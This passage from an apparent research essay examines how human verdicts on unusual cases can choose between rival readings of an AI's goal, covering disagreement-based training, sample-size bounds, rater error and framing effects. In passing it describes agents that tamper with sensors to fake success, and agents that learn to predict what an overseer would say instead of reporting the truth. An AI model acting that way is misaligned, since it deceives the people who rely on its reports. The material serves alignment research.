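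ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, trains the heads to disagree only where disagreement already seems likely. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, say 10%. The program computes how likely the heads are to give opposite answers on each unlabelled case, trains them to disagree more confidently on the top 10% of cases, and repeats. The correct pair incurs no penalty as long as the bound is no higher than the true rate for each way the readings can differ.

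Someone still has to choose the bound, and the best choice varied with the mix rate. In tests on six datasets at mix rates from 0.1 to 1, ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying a range of bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't sharply raise the loss on held-back data. This worked reasonably well, but they used the true answers to help choose the threshold for a sharp rise. They also warn that heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

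The ACE experiment most relevant to goals concerned measurement tampering. In one task, an agent has to keep a diamond in a vault, and sensors report whether it is there. In the trusted data, the diamond is there whenever all the sensors report it, and only then. In the untrusted data, an agent may have tampered with the sensors, and about 10% of the cases were fake successes. ACE had to tell the real successes from the fakes without using the untrusted sensor reports as labels. It came within 1% of the best method on the diamond task, and it did much better than the simple baselines on a second task built from generated stories. The best method on both tasks was a detector trained to spot sensors that contradict one another, but it needs examples of botched tampering, which a more capable agent might never leave behind.

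Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues had already used ACE on an agent that acts (*CoinRun*, 2023). In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent earns a reward for getting a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" were equivalent. The team then placed the coin at random. A normally trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels, hardly better than the 55.50% of an agent that always moved right. The ACE agent formed both hypotheses and reached 65.42% by pursuing the average of the two. After one choice between two pictures identified the right hypothesis, it reached 71.70%.

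### Picking cases from the list

Once there are rival readings, DivDis can pick cases for people to label either at random or by active querying, which adds up the differences between every pair of heads on each case and picks the cases with the highest totals. In a task that combined digits with pictures of cars and trucks, one active query was enough to find the better head, while random querying needed about 32. But people can label randomly chosen cases in advance, because the choice doesn't depend on the readings.

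Active querying works well for two readings, but with more it can choose cases that leave some pairs of readings unseparated. When three yes-or-no readings disagree, they always split two against one, so every split gives the same total. The surgical patient, the ventilator patient and the scanned mind therefore tie for first. An evaluator who took the top 16 cases from a hospital's records might get 16 surgical patients, which would separate the heart reading from the other two but not the brain reading from the information reading. It is safer to list separating cases for each pair of readings and take some from every list.

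Asking about the cases on which a single model is least certain takes fewer resources, but it fails here. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned the wrong feature also bases its confidence on that feature, so it is often sure of its answer on the cases it gets wrong. For example, a classifier that relies on the background can confidently mislabel a waterbird in a forest.

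Agreement between several models is also weak evidence when nobody has trained them to differ. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) found that networks of a common type can all extend a curve in the same wrong direction beyond their data, so their agreement "certifies nothing". *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that the correlation between learned world models' disagreement and their errors was 0.678 when the actions resembled those of the agent's usual policy, but 0.027 when the actions were random.

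This is a reason to collect some verdicts on strange cases where all the candidate readings agree. One example is a patient who will never be conscious again but whose heart and brainstem still work and whose stored memories are intact. Under all three readings of death, this patient is alive. Some people would disagree, and if most raters did, the list would be missing a reading.

Selecting cases for disagreement can also select for other traits. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) selects prompts on which automated judges disagree, and notes that the answers to these may be longer or more often cut off. Hard cases about death will probably also have longer and odder descriptions, and raters may react to the length.

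### What stood in for the person

None of these experiments has yet asked a person to judge a puzzling case. In Waterbirds, the correct label is whichever bird the dataset's makers pasted into the image. The makers of HappyFaces know both the word and the expression in each image. In the main ACE experiments, Daniels and colleagues used the datasets' true labels to decide which head had learned which concept. In CoinRun, the choice was between two pictures, and the rules of the game determine which is right.

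The task closest to a judgment uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with "attractive" as the label and a smile as the competing feature. People presumably differ about who is attractive, but the dataset records a single answer for each face. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same design for a language model. It takes restaurant reviews that come with sentiment labels and filters them so that every review that mentions the ambiance is positive and every other review is negative, then tests the model on 4,279 reviews that break the pattern.

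These experiments show that a few correct answers can pick out the right reading, but not that people can supply correct answers about a scanned mind. People can easily classify a duck in a forest, however unusual the picture is for the network, and questions about a scanned mind may be harder.

The definitions also leave out the difficulty. Daniels and colleagues define a human concept as a function C from inputs to labels, so every possible input has an answer, and they measure a classifier's error by how often it differs from C. This fits the reporting view, on which the goal already had a meaning for every case. The definition doesn't allow for the three women who might each be called "mother", or for the mass of an object at 0.6 of light speed if Field was right about it. On the settling view, there is no C for the strange cases until people create one.

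*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies a looser set-up in which each input has a set of correct labels. If "dead" and "alive" were both acceptable for the scanned person, neither the brain reading nor the information reading would be counted wrong, and the case would no longer help to choose between them. This set-up seems to describe some contested cases better, though it still doesn't cover cases with no correct answer.

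Some recent work handles rival readings without asking a person to choose between them. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, studied image classifiers that adapt to new, unlabelled pictures by becoming more confident. Five runs of one such method ended with almost the same confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Shamsi and colleagues therefore keep several versions, make them differ from one another and average their predictions, which raised accuracy by 3–4% when the pictures had several kinds of distortion. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) instead trains one classifier to do as well as possible in the worst of a range of plausible conditions, and gained 38.9 percentage points over normal training on a version of Waterbirds.

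Averaging is useful for classifying more pictures correctly. It is less useful for deciding what a goal means, because averaging the brain and information readings would count the scanned person as half dead. An agent could respond to that result cautiously, as the CoinRun agent did by pursuing both hypotheses, but someone eventually has to decide whether it may switch off the computer.

### Real verdicts on unusual cases

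In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) presented MoralExceptQA, a moral psychology dataset of 148 short stories in which someone might break a rule. They asked people in the United States whether breaking the rule would be all right in each story. The three rules were not to cut in line, not to interfere with someone else's property, and not to "cannonball" into the pool at a certain summer camp. The researchers invented the last rule, so nobody had settled opinions about its exceptions.

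They systematically varied whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, who would gain and who would suffer. In the property stories, for example, a stranger offers a man called Hank anything from $100 to $1 million to damage his neighbour's property, or threatens to kill Hank's son. The damage ranges from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house.

This design produces separating cases. Suppose the camp banned cannonballing because the splashes would ruin the children's art. A reading that follows the rule's wording and one that follows its purpose agree on an ordinary afternoon but differ on a day with no art class. Jin and colleagues found that InstructGPT, a language model of the time, tended to forbid the jump even then. It matched 64.36% of the verdicts overall, but always forbidding the exception would have matched 60.81%. These scores are out of date as a measure of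 language models, but they show again that a reading can match most verdicts without being right about any of the exceptions.

The verdicts also reveal cases that neither reading covers. In one story, the camp made the rule because the noise distracts children in the art tent, and a child has to jump in quickly to escape a bee. The jump breaks the rule's wording and presumably defeats its purpose, yet 70.27% of people allowed it. Matching their verdicts would require weighing the rule's purpose against what else is at stake.

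| Story | Share who would allow it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skips the line | 4.65% | no |
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar orders without waiting | 88.37% | yes |
| Hank breaks all his neighbour's windows for $100 | 3.33% | no |
| Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter to save his son's life | 86.67% | yes |
| A small child cannonballs quietly but with a big splash that could ruin the art | 31.67% | no |
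| A child cannonballs to escape a bee, although the noise distracts others | 70.27% | yes |

Jin and colleagues reduce each share to a yes or a no for their main scores, so the "no" in the small child's case counts exactly as much as the "no" in the window-breaker's. They also report how far each model's probabilities were from the actual shares, which keeps more of the information. They asked people what is permissible, which may differ from what the rule means. Their dataset is still a better model than Waterbirds for testing a transferred goal, because its labels are what people said when they faced the strange case.

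### How many verdicts are enough?

The shares in that table affect how many verdicts an evaluator needs. *Diversify and Disambiguate* analyses the simplest case, in which verdicts are never wrong.

Suppose an evaluator has N candidate readings, draws m cases at random from a collection, and gets one verdict on each case. A reading's true error rate is the share of the whole collection on which it is wrong. The best reading has error rate l₁ and the runner-up l₂, with a gap of Δ = l₂ − l₁. The evaluator will keep the reading with the highest agreement score, and wants the chance of keeping a worse one to be at most δ.

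A reading's measured error is one minus its agreement score. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from the true value. For any ε above zero,

P(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

Now set ε = Δ/2. If every reading's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best reading cannot fall behind, because the runner-up started at least Δ behind it. A wrong choice therefore requires at least one of the N measurements to be off by Δ/2 or more. The chance of that is at most the sum of the N separate chances:

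P(wrong choice) ≤ 2N e^(−mΔ²/2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

With two readings and a 5% risk of a wrong choice, the numerator is 2(ln 4 + ln 20), or about 8.76. If the evaluator uses only separating cases and one reading is right about all of them, Δ is 1, so 9 verdicts are enough. If the evaluator draws cases at random from a collection with a mix rate of 10%, Δ is at most 0.1, so the bound rises to 877. About 790 of those verdicts would be on cases where the two readings agree.

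The proof requires independent random draws, so it does not apply to a hand-picked list of the most extreme disagreements. One reading could match human verdicts better than another on the extreme cases but worse on the milder separating cases, which may be far more common. Evaluators can avoid this problem by listing the separating cases for a pair of readings and drawing from that list at random.

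Comparing readings in stages also helps. Suppose the right answers are that the surgical patient is alive, the ventilator patient dead and the scanned person alive, and that the evaluator draws cases equally from the three types. The information reading is never wrong, the brain reading is wrong a third of the time and the heart reading is always wrong. With N = 3 and Δ = 1/3, the bound is 87 verdicts. If the evaluator has already eliminated the heart reading, asking about scanned people alone lowers the bound to 9.

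### When verdicts can be wrong

People make mistakes, so suppose that each verdict has a chance η of being the opposite of the right answer, whatever the case and independently of the other verdicts. A reading with true error l now disagrees with a verdict in two ways. Either the reading is wrong and the verdict right, or the reading is right and the verdict wrong:

expected measured error = l(1 − η) + (1 − l)η = η + (1 − 2η)l

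The added η is the same for every reading, so it cancels when two readings are compared. But the gap between them shrinks from Δ to (1 − 2η)Δ, and the number of verdicts becomes

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / ((1 − 2η)²Δ²)

For two readings and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Chance that a verdict is wrong, η | Separating cases only (Δ = 1) | Random cases, a tenth of them separating (Δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 877 |
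| 0.1 | 14 | 1,370 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 2,435 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 5,478 |
| 0.4 | 220 | 21,911 |
| 0.45 | 877 | 87,641 |

These numbers are conservative. With two readings and no errors, a single separating case is enough to choose between them. At η = 0.2, a majority of 7 verdicts is right more than 95% of the time, and at η = 0.45 about 270 verdicts are enough for the same accuracy. But the bound works for any number of readings, and it correctly shows that the number of verdicts needed rises very steeply as η approaches one half.

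MoralExceptQA gives some idea of realistic values for η. If the majority is right, a randomly chosen person was wrong about the traveller 5% of the time and about the small child 32% of the time. The majority may be wrong, and on the settling view the minority may not have made a mistake. Still, the figures suggest that η can vary a great deal within one dataset, even when the stories are short and describe ordinary things. It may well be higher for scanned minds, since judgment tends to get worse as cases become less familiar.

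Asking about easier cases reduces the number of verdicts needed, provided those cases also separate the readings. The number needed is inversely proportional to (1 − 2η)², so one verdict at η = 0.2 gives as much evidence as 36 at η = 0.45. To separate the heart and brain readings, an evaluator can ask about surgical patients, whom almost everyone will judge correctly. No such easy case is available for the brain and information readings.

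The bound also assumes that each verdict comes from a newly drawn case and a newly drawn rater. Asking 877 raters about one scanned person would give a good estimate of the majority view of that person, but little information about other scanned people, such as one whose copy has lost ten years of memories. Jin and colleagues had about 60 to 86 answers for most of the stories in the table above, which is enough to estimate opinion on each. An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to choose between readings should usually spread the verdicts over more cases.

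### Errors that favour one reading

All of this assumes that errors are random. Suppose instead that the brain reading is correct, so the scanned person is dead, but the raters have heard the scan talk in the dead person's voice and, moved by this, 60% of them answer "alive". Then η is 0.6 and 1 − 2η is −0.2, so the verdicts tend to favor the information reading even though it is wrong. It wins about 85% of the time with 25 verdicts and practically every time with 877.

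When η is above one half, the expected scores are in the wrong order, and collecting more verdicts brings the measured scores closer to that order. The formula for the number of verdicts doesn't show this, because it squares (1 − 2η) and so gives the same number for η = 0.6 as for η = 0.4. An evaluator who didn't know whether η was above or below one half would collect 220 verdicts in either case and, at η = 0.6, be confident in the wrong conclusion.

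*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an extreme form of the problem. An agent is trained on a human engineer's labels to say whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These two goals give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Such code provides the separating cases, but if the engineer judges them, an agent that learned to predict the engineer will match every verdict.

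The same rival reading exists for any transferred goal. For example, an evaluator could add "a person has died when the raters would say so" to the heart, brain and information readings. If the raters answer consistently, this reading's agreement score is 1, and further verdicts from the same raters cannot count against it. This may be acceptable on the settling view, where the raters' answer makes a case count as a death. On the other two views, the raters can be wrong, and this reading would copy their mistakes.

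To detect a shared error, the evaluator has to change something other than the number of verdicts. If the evaluator suspects that the voice is influencing the raters, half of them could read a transcript of what the scan says instead. A large difference between the two groups would show that the presentation was affecting their verdicts.

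## Describing unfamiliar situations to raters

In every unfamiliar case, raters depend on someone else's decision about what to show them, whether they hear the scanned person talk or read a transcript. In the new model O₁, the scanned person may be only a long list of voltages in a rack of processors, and no rater can tell from that list whether "prevent deaths" covers the person. Someone first has to turn the list into words or pictures, which we call the description step.

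### The human answer is also a translation

Write D(x) for the description of a state x of O₁, and J for the rater's judgment of what they read. The verdict on x is then

v = J(D(x))

Describing a new state (D) and then judging the description (J) has the same form as de Blanc's method, with D in place of the map φ from new states to old ones and J in place of the old goal U. Together, D and J give a yes or a no for any state that someone describes, as a candidate reading does, so the agreement score compares two translations of the goal.

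This makes the test partly circular. The rater's judgment may owe nothing to any candidate reading, but the describer has to decide what the voltages amount to in ordinary terms, which is much the same question that the readings answer. Here are three descriptions of one scanned person, whom we will call Anna:

- Anna's body died in March. She now lives on a computer and talks to her daughter every evening.
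- Anna died in March. A program made from a scan of her brain now imitates her in conversation.
- Anna's body stopped working in March. A computer now runs a detailed model of her brain, which produces conversation much as her brain did.

None of these descriptions misreports the voltages. But the first uses "she" and "lives", which presuppose the information reading, and the second uses "died" and "imitates", which presuppose the brain reading. The third is more careful, but it omits Anna's memories and her daughter, which some raters would want to know about. An evaluator who has spent a month developing the brain reading may well write something like the second description. The verdicts would then favour the brain reading partly because the person who developed it wrote the questions.

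A description can also omit a distinction that matters. Suppose an evaluator asks a rater about 100 scanned people. Fifty scans are intact, and the other fifty have lost so many memories that the information reading counts those people as dead. If the evaluator describes all 100 as "a person whose scanned mind runs on a computer", a consistent rater must give them all the same verdict. The information reading then scores 0.5 whatever the verdict, even if the rater would have agreed with it every time after hearing about the lost memories.

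Armstrong gave a more familiar example in 2026. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. We side with Diogenes because we know what a chicken is. But suppose we had heard only that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. We would probably have concluded that the fellow was human, because a person can be small, pale and stupid. Armstrong tried this version on Claude 5 Fable, an AI model, which also took the fellow for a human and suggested that the objector use a chicken instead.

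"Small" and "pale" are fair descriptions of a plucked chicken, but "fellow" misleads because it already classifies the animal. Anyone in the room can look at the chicken and point out the mistake, but nobody can look past the description of Anna to check whether "she" was the right word.

### Reliably informed feedback

Armstrong considers the proposal to tell raters everything relevant, under the name "uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human", and argues that nobody can define it formally. A list of the future positions of atoms could be perfectly accurate but mean nothing to the person reading it. People need summaries in their own concepts that include what is important and leave out what isn't. Deciding what is important takes judgment, and it gets harder as situations become less normal.

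Armstrong asks, for instance, whether an AI describing a plan should mention its effects on insects. If the AI has concluded that insects feel no pain, it could leave those effects out, or it could explain its reasoning and let the person decide. Either choice affects the person's answer. Armstrong also points out that "uncoerced" is unclear. A threat with a gun is plainly coercion, but we would want to hear "do this or your child dies; no time to explain" if it were true.

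Armstrong thinks there may be no single best way to inform someone, but that many ways are terrible and some are clearly better than others, so he does not conclude that informed feedback is meaningless. Such comparisons are useful to an evaluator, who may not be able to prove that the third description of Anna is neutral but can still reject one that leaves out the computer.

One remedy is to have several people write the descriptions separately, without seeing the candidate readings. This removes the most direct form of the circularity, in which someone who favours a reading also writes the cases. If one person writes "lives on" and another writes "imitates", the evaluator can also compare the raters' verdicts to see how much the wording matters. In a stricter version, a supporter of each reading writes the most favourable accurate description they can, and the other supporters strike out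 anything false. If raters still call Anna alive after reading the description by the brain reading's supporter, the description probably did not produce that verdict.

People who describe a case independently still share a language and a source of information. Their words for living and dying developed around ordinary deaths. They also rely on a report from the agent or its instruments rather than reading voltages themselves, so if the report omits that someone pauses Anna's program every night, five independent descriptions will omit it too. An evaluator can catch some lost distinctions by giving another person a description and the records of two cases, then asking which case it describes. If that person can't tell, the description doesn't distinguish the two cases.

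### How much do wording and order change verdicts?

In the classic experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second.

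Professional philosophers, who think carefully about such cases for a living, are also influenced by the order in which they see them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral scenarios in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three. The same researchers tried to eliminate these effects in a larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and was told to think about other ways of describing the case.

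Some scenarios were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack where it kills one person instead. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the order alone moved its rating from slightly good to slightly bad. That is a shift of 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with only 0.18 for Push.

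The philosophers were also as sensitive as the other academics to whether outcomes were described as people saved or people dying. On their first such problem, 32% of philosophers chose the risky option when it was about people saved and 79% when it was about people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. The forced delay roughly doubled the time people spent on the trolley cases but did not detectably reduce the effects. Expertise in these specific problems did not detectably reduce them either, and neither did having had a stable opinion about them beforehand.

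These participants may have been responding sensibly to what the words suggested. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's proposal that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better in that version. They reply that the wording should then have affected answers to both problems equally, but answers to the second were closer to an even split. They also expected experts to know that the numbers were exact. A describer can't avoid such suggestions by being accurate, since "200 people will be saved" is accurate.

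The effect is smaller in the literature as a whole. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive and negative wordings of a moral choice. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, or roughly 60% choosing an option under one wording and 40% under the other if opinion is otherwise evenly divided. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22, or about 55% against 45%. The effects also varied a good deal between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

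### Raters of AI systems

People who rate AI systems show similar effects. Developers often train models on such ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two existing datasets of ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In one, people had scored how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. For 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

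The second request does mention a purpose, more power, that might sound legitimate to someone who knows little about reactors. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the difference as a constructed preference, a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than an opinion they already had. They think people do this in novel scenarios, and that the resulting judgments still partly reflect what matters to them. In other cases, people seem to have no opinion at all. One person scored the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

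Raters' answers depend on the question as well as the description. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips of an agent's behaviour. In one of their examples, a vehicle loses a point per move, gains a point per coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. One clip has the higher score and the other shows better decisions, so a rater's preference depends on which of these they have in mind. Changing only the question moved people's preferences towards the intended standard, though the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. In Anna's case, the corresponding choice is between asking whether she is dead and asking whether the agent should have prevented her death.

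Raters can rank two cases in the opposite order depending on what else they see. In experiments in *Moral preference reversals*, people who judged acts separately rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few. When they saw the two acts side by side, they rated the direct killing as less bad. Anna may likewise seem more alive next to an ordinary corpse than next to her daughter. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a milder effect in ordinary labelling work. After several highly subjective texts in a row, one annotator felt inclined to score the next ones as less subjective.

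The layout of a task also affects ratings, even when the material is ordinary. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people who saw both questions on one screen labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive language. When the questions were instead asked in a particular order, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of 3,000 tweets and found that the overall share of positive labels had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across five versions of the task. That variation is modest, but tweets are familiar to raters, and it may be larger for unfamiliar situations.

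### Do most verdicts survive rewording?

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that philosophers have made too much of these effects, since evidence that wording influences some moral judgments doesn't show that it decides most of them. In one experiment reviewed in the paper, people read about a man who lies to sell a faulty car and say whether lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger. 88% said it was worse when the stranger's version came first, and 66% did when the friend's version came first. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton infers that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. The average across the studies that found an effect is about 80%.

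This is a useful correction, but the arithmetic gives a best case. If one person switches from yes to no and another from no to yes, the two changes cancel and the totals stay the same. Suppose a share p of one group says yes, and a share q of a similar group says yes under the other wording. The share of people who would answer differently could be anything from |p − q| up to whichever is smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. For the experiments above, this gives:

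| What changed | Judgment | Share under each version | People who would change their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" or "die" (Tversky and Kahneman) | choose the certain option | 72% and 22% | 50% to 94% |
| "Saved" or "die" (philosophers, 2015) | choose the risky option | 32% and 79% | 47% to 89% |
| Order (all academics, 2015) | Switch and Push are equally good or bad | 24% and 45% | 21% to 69% |
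| Order (the faulty car) | worse to lie to a friend | 88% and 66% | 22% to 46% |

The upper limits are unrealistic because they require as many people as possible to move against the general trend, while the lower limits require nobody to. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, similarly objected that experiments with separate groups can't accurately estimate how many judgments framing changes. They tested four types of framing by giving both versions to the same people, and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

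People who are asked about the same case twice sometimes change their answers. In an experiment reported in *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), people rated moral dilemmas again after six to eight days, and on average 14% of the ratings changed enough to count as a revised verdict. An evaluator who rewords a case and sees 20% of people change their answer should therefore find out how many would have changed it without the rewording.

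Demaree-Cotton also considers the worry that several framing effects could operate at once. If each of three effects had an independent 20% chance of deciding a verdict, the chance that none of them did would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Nobody had tested whether such effects combine in this way, and they may well not. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, raises the different concern that wording can change how strongly people hold a verdict without changing the verdict itself. A yes-or-no agreement score would not detect this.

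Even if 80% is about right for the dilemmas in these experiments, it would be risky to assume the same figure for scanned minds. Part of Demaree-Cotton's defence is that framing matters less when people have strong opinions, and most people don't have strong opinions on the unusual dilemmas used in the published experiments. The figure for everyday moral judgments should therefore be higher than 80%. This is a good defence of everyday morality, but it counts against the test of a transferred goal, because the cases that separate the remaining readings tend to be unusual, so verdicts on them should be less stable than verdicts on lying about a car.

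In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) collected 2,400 judgments of factual claims in several wordings and reported framing effects only for topics that people said they knew well, which seems to suggest that wording matters less in unfamiliar situations. On unfamiliar topics, people accepted between 44% and 57% of the false claims whatever the wording. But those rates are close to guessing, and the paper compared them with chance rather than comparing the wordings with each other. On familiar topics, people also accepted 66% of the false claims in their original wording, and that rate can't be an effect of rewording. I read the result as showing that people who have no idea about a factual question tend to guess. It is weak evidence about a question like Anna's, where a rater may react strongly to the words "lives" and "imitates"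 without having any prior opinion about scanned minds.

Framing effects are also hard to identify in unfamiliar cases, and no experiment of this kind can remove that difficulty. A framing effect is a change of verdict caused by a change of wording that leaves the case the same, so identifying one requires knowing that the case is the same. In the disease problem, subtraction shows that it is. People disagree about this even in ordinary dilemmas. Demaree-Cotton doubts that replacing "Jim" with "you" is a mere change of wording, because you know things about yourself that you don't know about Jim. In Anna's case, a supporter of the brain reading would say that "she now lives on a computer" is false and that raters who accept it have been misled. A supporter of the information reading would say the same about "imitates". An evaluator can see that the verdicts differ, but would have to answer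 the question under test to decide whether the difference is a framing effect or a sensible response to different claims.

### Separating the effect of wording from the effect of the case

An evaluator can measure how much the choice of description affects raters' judgments without deciding which description is right. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from the pupils and how much from the particular questions and markers. It treats the questions and markers as samples from a larger collection that the examiner could equally well have used. In a test of a transferred goal, the cases take the place of pupils and the descriptions take the place of questions.

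Suppose raters mark each case on a scale from −1 (certainly alive) to +1 (certainly dead). Several people write descriptions of every case, and each description goes to a fresh group of raters, so that nobody sees the same case twice. The ratings then vary for three main reasons:

- Cases really differ. An ordinary corpse gets higher ratings than a patient in surgery under any wording. Call this variance 0.10.
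- A wording can affect one case more than another. The word "patient" may make a ventilator patient seem alive while doing nothing for a corpse. Call this case-by-wording variance 0.05.
- Raters differ from one another, and each has good and bad moments. Call this remainder 0.20. (It includes differences between raters that persist under every wording, which need separate treatment.)

These numbers are invented for illustration. With w wordings and n ratings of each case in total, the reliability of a case's average rating is

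reliability = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05/w + 0.20/n)

This is the share of the variation between the cases' average ratings that comes from the cases themselves. More raters shrink the last term but leave the middle one alone:

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 20 raters | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.01) | 0.625 |
| 1 wording, 200 raters | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.001) | 0.66 |
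| 5 wordings, 4 raters each | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01 + 0.01) | 0.83 |
| 20 wordings, 1 rater each | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.0025 + 0.01) | 0.89 |

With one wording, reliability could not exceed 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67, however many people answered. Twenty raters spread over five wordings give much more reliable results than two hundred who all read the same one. The last design is the most reliable, but someone has to write 20 descriptions of every case, and writing them carefully may cost more than hiring raters.

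An evaluator who uses only one wording cannot detect this problem. The case-by-wording variance looks like real differences between cases, so the evaluator would estimate the case variance as 0.15 and the reliability as 0.15/0.16, or 0.94, when the true reliability is 0.625. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) discusses an extreme case, in which an AI judge always gives the same answer to the same wording. Its reliability on repetition is 1.000, even if another wording would have changed its answers. Reiter and colleagues found a less extreme gap when seven language models labelled the tweets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, median agreement was 0.91 when a model repeated the same task and 0.76 when the researchers changed the task's design.

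To estimate the three variances, the evaluator needs a pilot study that presents every case in every wording. Suppose there are five wordings, and four raters judge each case in each wording. The variance within these groups of four estimates the remainder directly, at 0.20. Next, the evaluator averages each group's ratings and subtracts the average effects of its case and wording. The resulting values have a variance of 0.10. Differences among the four raters account for 0.20/4 = 0.05 of this, so the other 0.05 is the case-by-wording variance. Finally, the average ratings of whole cases have a variance of 0.12. Subtracting 0.05/5 for wordings and 0.20/20 for raters leaves 0.10 for the cases.

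The evaluator can use these estimates to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has run yet, as in the table above. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that testers have traditionally used this calculation, known as a decision study, to choose how many raters, items and occasions to use within their budget. A pilot with only three or four wordings gives a rough estimate of the case-by-wording variance, so it would be unwise to rely on the second decimal place.

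The formula leaves out one effect that matters for yes-or-no verdicts. A wording might push every case towards "dead" by the same amount. The cases stay in the same order, but some cross the line between yes and no, which changes the agreement scores. If this shift has a variance of 0.02 across wordings, the evaluator should add 0.02/w to the denominator. One wording with 20 raters then gives 0.56, and five wordings with four raters each give 0.81.

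The effect of order is easier to deal with. If each rater sees the cases in a different random order, that effect becomes part of the remainder, and adding raters reduces it. Having different people describe different cases helps in a similar way when the evaluator only wants to compare two readings over many cases. Each describer's bias then affects only a few cases and may cancel against another's, unless most describers lean the same way.

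The method also can't detect a flaw that all the wordings share. Suppose all five describers worked from a report that didn't mention the nightly pauses in some people's programs, and that 0.02 of the apparent variance of 0.10 between cases comes from this omission. The pilot study would still give a reliability of 0.83, but the share that reflects what raters would have said about the full facts would be at most 0.08/0.12, or 0.67. A sixth description based on the same report would not reveal the omission. Someone would have to check the records of what the computer was doing and notice that those programs stop at night.

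## Why judgment is weakest in the least familiar cases

Suppose someone does check the records, and every rater learns that Anna's program stops at night. Their verdicts on her may still be poor evidence, because raters can go wrong even with a complete and fair description. Four causes matter most, and all of them tend to become more common as cases become stranger:

| Cause | In Anna's case | Would more information help? |
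|---|---|---|
| The rater lacks a fact or can't understand it | The rater doesn't realise that the program preserves Anna's memories | Yes, if the rater can take it in |
| The rater answers an easier question | "Does she sound like Anna?" replaces "Is she alive?" | Sometimes, if the rater notices the swap |
| The rater has had no feedback on such cases | Nobody has ever found out that a verdict on a scanned person was wrong | Not by itself, because skill comes from practice with known outcomes |
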